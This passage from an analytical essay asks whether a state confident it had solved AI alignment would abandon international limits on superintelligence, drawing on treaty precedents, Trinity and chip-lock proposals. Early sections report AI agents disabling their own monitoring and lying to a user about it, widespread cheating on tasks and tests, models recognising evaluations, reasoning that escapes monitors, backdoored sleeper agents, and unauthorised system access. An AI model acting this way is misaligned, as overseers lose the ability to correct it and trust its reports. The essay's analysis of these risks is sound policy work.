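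A state would have real control that its rivals lacked only if all four were true. If a rival had the method too, the state would be safe from its own AI but would have no lead. If the system obeyed only the company that built it, the danger would be gone for the company but not for the state.

### How well present systems behave

Evidence from late 2026 makes even the most modest claim hard to support. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. Both agents considered whether to leave the safeguards alone but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no "satisfying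 explanation".

OpenAI found and published both cases, so its oversight partly worked. But the cases weaken any argument that a system is aligned because its record is clean, since an agent that interferes with its monitor may also prevent anyone from recording what it does next.

Safety also varies greatly between developers. The security start-up Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. It covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

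A government could therefore be right to think its own country's AI is safer than a rival's, and in Tan's formula that belief gives a state a reason to deploy first. But models from both countries did badly, including those from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai and one from the American company Nvidia. The two worst results came from SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, both American-owned. Google DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8 per cent of runs, so models from a single company can differ almost as much as models from different companies.

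Rankings also depend on the test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in September 2026, reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. AISI simulated every action and had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity. A later version of the model went on to do best in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have corrected the problem between versions, or the two tests may measure different things. A government that wanted reassurance could choose the result it preferred.

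Asking the systems themselves is not a reliable check. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, when users challenged the models about the cheating, fewer than half said that breaking the rules was wrong. The institute found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and its researchers suspect that training and alignment techniques are the cause. If they are right, cheating won't necessarily get worse as AI advances, but it also won't disappear by itself.

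A system may also get good results because it has recognised the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that can sometimes detect this. One copy of a model turns a set of activations, the numbers inside the network at a given moment, into a written description. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about what was going on inside the network.

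Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool helped reveal cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The tool's training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

Testing would have limits even if no system could recognise a test. Someone who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand such trials therefore rule out rates above about 0.3 per cent, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million. The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a system behaves differently once it recognises a test, more of the same tests add almost nothing.

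### From present systems to far stronger ones

A state that built superintelligence in breach of an agreement would be betting that its alignment method worked on systems nobody had yet seen. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, gives reasons for caution in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team studies what happens inside AI models. It long hoped to explain neural networks completely, but this has proved difficult, and it now concentrates on research that should improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to support its monitoring of models in use, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

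The older method is to read a model's answers and its written reasoning. This is becoming less informative because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

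New tools may make up for this loss. But for now, a government that applied today's results to a superintelligence would be relying on its methods where they are likely to be weakest.

A record of successful predictions would be better evidence. A laboratory could announce in advance how its method would perform on its next model, and repeat this for several generations. If the predictions kept coming true, outsiders would have some reason to believe its engineers understood the method. Whether the method would work on a superintelligence would still be uncertain, since a superintelligence might have abilities that no earlier system had, including the ability to defeat the method.

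### Whose orders the system follows

Private companies build most advanced AI, so a company that stood to profit from the news would probably be the one to tell a government that alignment was solved. Even if the system did exactly what its developers intended, the government might be wrong about what they intended.

Such a mistake could be hard to discover. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to usually write sound computer code but insert flaws when given a particular cue. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A disloyal employee or a foreign spy might in principle do something similar to a government's AI. To rule that out, the government would need its own engineers to examine how the company trained the system and who could change it afterwards.

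It is also unclear who "us" refers to. A president, a legislature and an army may give conflicting orders, and an AI that obeys one of them could be dangerous to the others.

### Why somebody is likely to be wrong

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. All the members mean well, and each judges separately whether the action would do more good than harm. The action happens if even one member approves, so the decision falls to the most optimistic member, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

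Suppose that a superintelligence would be unsafe, and that five actors each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. The same calculation gives the following results for other groups.

| Each actor's chance of a false conclusion | 2 actors | 5 actors | 10 actors |
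|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |

Developers would also have to make this judgement more than once. If five developers each assessed two unsafe models a year, with a 2 per cent chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false conclusion would be 18 per cent in the first year and 45 per cent over three years. In the RAND game, one confident government is enough to end restraint on both sides.

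A race makes a state more likely to conclude wrongly that alignment is solved. A laboratory that reports success may win money and permission to go ahead, while one that reports doubts gives its rivals time to catch up. Yuri Ovchinnikov won Soviet support for modern biology by promising weapons, and an alignment researcher could win support by promising safety to officials, who will often want to believe it.

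Safety cases, the structured arguments developers write to show that a system is safe to deploy, can make this worse. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this evidence is becoming weaker, because pressure to move quickly reduces scrutiny and AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody really understands. They propose that whoever makes the decision should have to explain the argument, make predictions from it, challenge it, and list what they don't understand. They have worked out such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet given them to anyone.

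The main reply to the 41 per cent figure is that errors need not be independent. If all five actors saw the same evidence and reasoned in the same way, the chance that any of them was wrong would fall to 10 per cent, although all five would then be wrong together. Outside review could help more. If reviewers caught 70 per cent of each actor's false conclusions, the chance of at least one surviving would fall from 41 to 14 per cent. If nobody could act until three of the five had independently reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistake would be below 1 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to the group in some such way, though this causes delay whenever the optimist is right.

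Some evidence is already public. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by the evaluation group METR, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. These steps are voluntary, and both companies are American. A Chinese official might doubt a review by an organisation that an American company had chosen, and an American official would probably have the same doubt if a Chinese company had chosen the reviewer.

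### The calculation before Trinity

American physicists once had to make a comparable judgement in secret. In the summer of 1942 a group met at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller realised that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans that would spread and destroy all complex life. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meetings, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person.

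Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. For the fire to spread, fusion would have to heat the air faster than radiation carried the energy away. Teller, Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin calculated both rates for nitrogen and found that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature. Their report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, is dated August 1946, a year after the first test. *Ignition of the Atmosphere* concludes that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommends more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

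Stafford and colleagues write that the physicists remained worried until the bomb test, code-named Trinity, and went ahead partly because they feared a German bomb. But Germany had surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test on 16 July, so that reason no longer applied. Before the explosion, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite and, if it did, whether the fire would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. James Conant, one of the project's overseers, later wrote that the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

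The physicists were right, and they had better grounds for confidence than an AI developer has today. They could use known physics to calculate an upper limit on the danger at temperatures far beyond any they had tested. Nobody has a theory of AI that puts a similar limit on how a superintelligence would behave.

Their way of deciding is less reassuring, because the people who checked the calculation all worked inside the secret project and nobody consulted the other countries whose populations would have died if it was wrong. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord compares this success with the designers' mistake about lithium before Castle Bravo. They got one important fusion calculation right and another wrong, which Ord considers far too unreliable a record when everyone's survival is at stake.

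German leaders had considered a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him a chain reaction would stay under control, and that this possibility did not please Hitler. The two rival projects could not compare their reasoning. If the danger had been real, the world's safety would have depended on both projects recognising it.

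### Would a solution stay private?

A state that had solved alignment might not know that it was the only one, just as Germany did not know that it alone had the new nerve agents. To be sure of its lead, a government would have to know what every rival laboratory had discovered but not published.

The lead might also be short. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish measurements that would show whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, which made everyone else's silence pointless. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse. Wartime secrecy was much stricter, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which exploded a close copy in August 1949.

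An alignment method might spread faster than a bomb design, because a rival that already had advanced AI could use it without first producing a material like plutonium. The method would spread more slowly if it required unpublished know-how or a lot of computing power.

Much of the relevant research is already public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions of their tool for popular open models. In December 2025, Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving from seeking complete explanations of neural networks to working on practical problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Laboratories working on the same problems in such similar ways may make the same discovery without theft.

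Researchers in the United States and China also work together more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. A government could still classify a decisive result, and probably would if it thought the result would win the race.

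The state might instead share its alignment method with a rival that it feared was about to deploy an unsafe system. This could remove the danger without a race to deploy first. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the United States could share early permissive action links because the designs were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. An alignment method might be harder to separate from the rest of a country's AI. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both safer and more useful. Joint work could help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give one side a chance to plant a hidden flaw.

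Bucknall and colleagues therefore think research on verification and shared protocols may be better suited to cooperation between rivals. Such research would help rivals check each other's systems, but sharing it is much less than sharing a solution to alignment. A rival might also distrust a solution it was offered, as Gorbachev distrusted Reagan's offer to share missile defence.

A flawed alignment method could spread in the same ways as a sound one. Spies who stole it would also learn that its owners trusted it, so their state might test it less carefully than a method its own engineers had invented. Both states would then rely on the same error, and each would take the other's confidence as a sign that the method worked.

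## What would still restrain rivals, and how an AI agreement could end

Suppose one state has a sound method of controlling superintelligence and no rival does. It has also agreed not to build superintelligence, but the danger that persuaded it to sign no longer applies to its own systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American lead, argued in 2024 that such an agreement would be unstable anyway, because a party could break out quickly and the prize for doing so would be enormous. But Katzke and Futerman argued later that year that a prize of that size gives both sides a reason to hold back.

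### The trust dilemma with one danger removed

Their case rests on three dangers that a racing state would face: war with its rival, loss of control over the system, and a concentration of power at home that could end liberal democracy in the United States. They think these dangers would make each state prefer a world without superintelligence to building one itself. That would make the race a trust dilemma, or coordination game, whereas people who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* puts numbers on the pro-racing view and then disputes it.

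| Outcome for one state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 10 | 3 |
| **It races alone** | 2 | 4 |
| **Both race** | 1 | 2 |
| **Only its rival races** | 0 | 0 |

Both arguments depend only on the order of the payoffs, but the sizes of the payoffs determine how much trust restraint needs. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state with the trust dilemma's payoffs expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. With the prisoner's dilemma's payoffs, a state does better by racing however likely the rival is to hold back.

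A solution to alignment makes racing alone more attractive. If the value of racing alone rises from 2 to 6, the state must be at least 20 per cent confident that its rival is keeping its word in order to keep to the agreement itself. At 9, it must be at least 50 per cent confident. Above 10, it races even if it is certain that the rival is keeping its word. Whether the agreement survives therefore depends on how much war and the concentration of power reduce the value of racing alone.

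The danger of war would remain even if superintelligence were aligned. Katzke and Futerman reason that a superintelligence able to defeat any army could also disable a rival's nuclear forces. The rival might therefore attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. A state could escape this risk only if it kept the project secret, its rivals had not grasped what superintelligence could do, or they expected to win the race themselves.

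Proof of alignment would not reassure such a rival. If it doubted the proof, it would fear that the system might escape control. If it accepted the proof, it would fear how an enemy might use an obedient system, and the two governments would now mainly fear each other instead of the technology they once both feared.

But this danger might not stop a confident state. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is hopeless because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, but an alignment method is much easier to hide than a data centre. A state might keep its method secret and use data centres it already had. It might also doubt that anyone would bomb a nuclear power over a computer program.

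The danger to democracy also remains, and alignment could make it worse. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman compare the system to a soldier, who ought to refuse an illegal order, but a system aligned only to its operators might obey one.

But the people who decide whether to build it may be the ones who would gain that power, and they may not see this as a drawback. An autocrat has no democracy to protect, though he might worry about which general or engineer controlled the system. Legislators and voters have better reasons to object, but they would first have to know about the project. This danger is a good reason for public oversight, but it would probably do little to restrain a determined leader.

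*Against racing to AGI* adds a slower danger that alignment would not remove. Even if every system obeyed its user, competition might push people to hand over one decision after another until they no longer controlled their own institutions. A government that thinks it can win within a year is unlikely to give this danger much weight. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, any remaining restraint on a state that has solved alignment comes mostly from the fear of attack.

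### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a strategy on that fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state trying to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It could continue after alignment is solved, because it requires only that each side fear the other's success.

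Sabotage has to come in time, though, and do enough damage. A state expecting sabotage could spread its chips across many sites or bury them. The attacker would also need to know how close the project was to completion, which is harder to observe than a missile silo.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would write the threat into a treaty. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that advocates a long halt. It allows any party with credible evidence of a superintelligence project to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, these are a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and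 the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. A great power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its own territory.

Governments could also misjudge a rival's progress. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, the editors summarise Karl Mueller's warning that fear of a rival's breakthrough could lead to an attack even if the breakthrough was impossible. A government that announced that it had solved alignment might therefore provoke an attack on its AI project, even if the project was going to fail.

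### If nuclear deterrence survives

The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI would give a state less of an advantage than either side of this dispute assumes. To escape nuclear deterrence, the state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to locate every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb and destroy them all at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, because nobody could rehearse the attack against a real enemy. The enemy could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by tossing a coin, which even an AGI could not predict because it would lack the necessary information.

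A missile defence would face a similar problem, since a state that could not get its missiles through might smuggle bombs in instead. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population about 7 per cent the size of America's but is still very dangerous to invade. He expects nuclear weapons to protect a country in the same way from a rival made rich by AI.

He allows for exceptions. If an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, he is not sure what anyone could do about it. Better targeting might help China in the first stages of an attack on Taiwan, for example, even if neither side's nuclear forces were at risk. A state might also gain a temporary advantage before its rival had time to protect its forces. With these exceptions, a state could still gain a lot, though less than world domination.

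If Fearon is right, states are less tempted to break an agreement, but they also have less of the fear of war on which Katzke and Futerman rely, because a rival that trusts its nuclear weapons has less reason to bomb a data centre. A state has more to gain from building superintelligence, and more reason to expect an attack, if superintelligence would be decisive than if it would not.

Trouble is most likely when the two governments disagree about how large an advantage AI would give. A state that expects a decisive advantage may break out of the agreement while its rival, trusting in deterrence, has made no preparations to stop it. Or a state may build a system it considers useful but limited, and its rival may attack because it expects to lose everything.

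### Bargains made before anyone knows the winner

Rivals could instead make winning less important. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests that the United States and China could promise that whichever built superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The paper argues that a state would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. The average is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of getting nothing. The gains might also be so large that a modest share would be worth more than victory in a destructive contest.

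Such a bargain has to come early. Suppose that two evenly matched states each value a share of the gains at the square root of that share, a common way to represent dislike of risk. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, so each would accept any guaranteed share above 25 per cent. If one of them then solves alignment and puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent, it will accept no less than 81 per cent. A deal is still possible, but the rival can get no more than 19 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that once the winner has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share anything.

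The last point is also the main objection to the bargain, because a winner strong enough to dominate the world could break its promise. A state that expects this will discount the promise when it is made. The bargain would be more believable if Fearon were right, since the loser could then still defend itself. Sharing something before the race ended, such as ownership of the data centres, would also help, because the loser would not have to rely entirely on the winner's goodwill.

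### How existing treaties let parties leave

If negotiators expect alignment to be solved one day, they could write a lawful way to respond into the agreement. Finke looked for precedents in eight treaties or treaty families on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, germ weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None has criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses are mostly for states that want to leave while the problem remains.

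Several of these clauses let a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", as the United States did when it left the ABM Treaty. Each state judges for itself whether this has happened, although others may not accept its decision. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice expired, and declared its withdrawal again in 2003, which the United States, among others, still does not recognise. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, ended for all parties two years after any one of them gave notice, as Japan did.

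A state might still be able to leave an AI treaty that had no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars withdrawal from such a treaty, but it allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. A state that had solved alignment could try this argument if the treaty was based on the danger of misalignment and did not mention a solution. If the treaty did mention one, the argument would be much weaker because the parties had foreseen the change. A relaxation condition might therefore make it harder to leave lawfully in any other way.

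### Seven relaxation conditions

Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The cap rises once a relaxation condition is met. He grades seven possible conditions by four standards. The first is accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it on paper. The second is verifiability, or how easily the parties can tell that somebody has met it. The other two are how much freedom the condition leaves each state and how well it has worked in earlier treaties.

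| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom of states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| **Fixed time limit** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Withdrawal after extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **No harmful AI incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **One global AI project** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| **Progress in preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
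| **Conditions written later** | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

If the agreement sets no condition for relaxing the cap, the cap stays until all the parties agree to lift it. A time limit is simple, as the five-year balloon ban was, but companies can spend the last year preparing to race. Requiring a record free of incidents is easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident, and safe behaviour by weak systems proves little about strong ones. If relaxing the cap requires all the parties to join one global project, any of them can block it by staying out.

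Progress in preparedness includes alignment research and society's ability to cope with AI. It has the best grade for accuracy, and it is the condition a confident state would claim to have met. Its verifiability is graded "medium", which seems generous. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could take part, several people did so within five days. States that relied on the first result would have relaxed a treaty's limits too soon.

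A council of experts could judge the evidence, but the parties would have to agree on what to ask it. If they asked it to estimate the chance of human extinction over 25 years with and without the agreement, a government might weigh the risks differently and reject its answer. The parties could instead agree to relax the treaty once researchers solved a list of particular problems, like those set by the Millennium Prize in mathematics. One candidate is a complete account of the concepts an AI system uses to reach its outputs. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned from seeking complete explanations to more practical work, so a treaty with that condition might never be relaxed.

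Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval. All the parties would have to accept the conditions. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

This protects the agreement from a state that wants to relax it alone, but only for five years. A confident state could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the term to run out. The cap would also weaken during that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system trained at the cap at the end of the five years would be as capable as one trained with about 240 times as much computing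 power at the start.

Finke designed the notice period for a different danger, in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. He set it at four months because that is the fastest a large data centre has been built so far. A party that had solved alignment would already have its data centres, so its rivals might have less time than he intends. He also assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead lasted under the cap, four months' warning would not be enough to close it.

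### Who would declare alignment solved

Scher and colleagues propose much tighter limits. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit several existing models exceeded, and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a monitored building. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable, which addresses the weakness of capping computing power alone.

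They suggest lifting the limits after alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and there is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a global AI project that proceeds with caution. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. A secret breakthrough by one state would not meet any of these conditions.

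However, these conditions appear in the explanation that accompanies the draft treaty, not in its articles. The treaty has no end date, and its executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can amend it only by consensus. In practice, two governments would decide whether alignment was solved, and each would have a veto. A government that was behind in AI development could withhold consent even if its own scientists were convinced.

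### A withdrawal, month by month

Imagine that one of these two powers announces on 1 January that it has solved alignment, and gives notice that it is leaving.

| Date | Under Finke's proposal | Under Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| **1 January** | Four months' notice begins | Twelve months' notice begins |
| **1 February** | The state prepares data centres and training data, and its rival gives notice too | Inspectors oversee the removal or disabling of the state's large chip clusters |
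| **1 May** | The state may train a system of any size | The state is still bound and is losing its chips |
| **1 June** | Its rival is free as well | The state is still bound |
| **Next 1 January** | Both may have been racing for seven months | The state leaves without large clusters or advanced chip-making equipment |

Under either text, the state would first have to explain why good news was an extraordinary event that justified leaving. It could say that its rival might be building an unsafe system in secret, and that waiting was therefore dangerous. This argument would be a diplomatic version of Tan's "saviour premium", and nobody would have the authority to overrule it.

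Finke's version would then probably turn into a race by early summer. He assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, so a state that leaves risks little more than its reputation. The four months would still be useful if the solution was wrong, because foreign scientists could look for the mistake in whatever evidence the state had published. But their governments would meanwhile be preparing to race, in case the solution was right.

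Under the stricter draft, a confident state would gain nothing by leaving lawfully, because it would have to give up the chips it needed to build a superintelligence. It would be more likely to keep the chips and stop cooperating within weeks. The council could impose penalties only by consensus, and the state could block them because it would still have its seat. Its rival would therefore have to decide alone whether to attack, perhaps as early as February. The draft would permit that attack, as it would after a lawful exit.

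Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the chips intact makes a breakout quicker. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would give everyone time to respond, but would also deprive them of the ordinary AI services the draft tries to preserve.

Leaving is easy under one design and nearly an act of war under the other. A state confident in its solution might avoid either kind of exit by keeping the solution secret.

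### Making it less attractive to leave

Verification may be enough in a trust dilemma, but once one state would rather race alone, even perfect inspectors can only warn its rival of a breakout. The warning helps only if the rival can act on it in time. If a breakout takes six months, inspectors notice it after one, and the rival needs four months to catch up or stop it, the rival has a month to spare. If a better method shortens the breakout to four months, the same inspections leave the rival a month too late.

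Joint certification would give a state confident in its method of controlling AI a reason to stay in the agreement, if it expected a fair review. Scientists from both sides could test the method under supervision, and the draft by Scher and colleagues allows exceptions to its limits for safety evaluations. But the rival could veto the method. Finke suggests that the consent of some of the parties might be enough, so that no single government could block approval. With only two great powers, though, outvoting one of them would probably make it leave.

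The confident state could win its rival's consent by sharing the method. Both could then build safe systems, and the rival would no longer have to veto development to avoid defeat. But the first state would lose its lead, and each would face a superintelligence that obeyed the other. They would still need to bargain over power and territory, so sharing the method and dividing the gains work better together than separately.

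The parties could also build limits into the chips. In *Part III* of a series on such devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done and bind it to rules for future use. If rivals did not trust a common design, each side could supply a processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors gave matching results. Scher and colleagues mention stronger versions, in which chips need regular approval from several countries or each power can permanently shut down the other's clusters.

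Unlike inspection, these locks would reduce what a state could gain by leaving the agreement. They would also give its rival a weapon, since the rival could switch off the chips in a dispute unrelated to superintelligence. Older chips without locks would remain a problem, as would secret factories.

Tampering is a further risk. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in a thousand. If *n* devices have been compromised, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63 per cent for a thousand compromised devices but 10 per cent for a hundred. Random checks would therefore protect reasonably well against large-scale training, which would need many such devices, but much less well against the theft of a finished model, which might need only one.

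Countries would have to agree on the design, oversee the factories and replace or register their existing chips, which could take years. They would also have to begin while each still feared its own AI systems, because a state that already expected to leave the agreement would have little reason to let a rival lock its chips.
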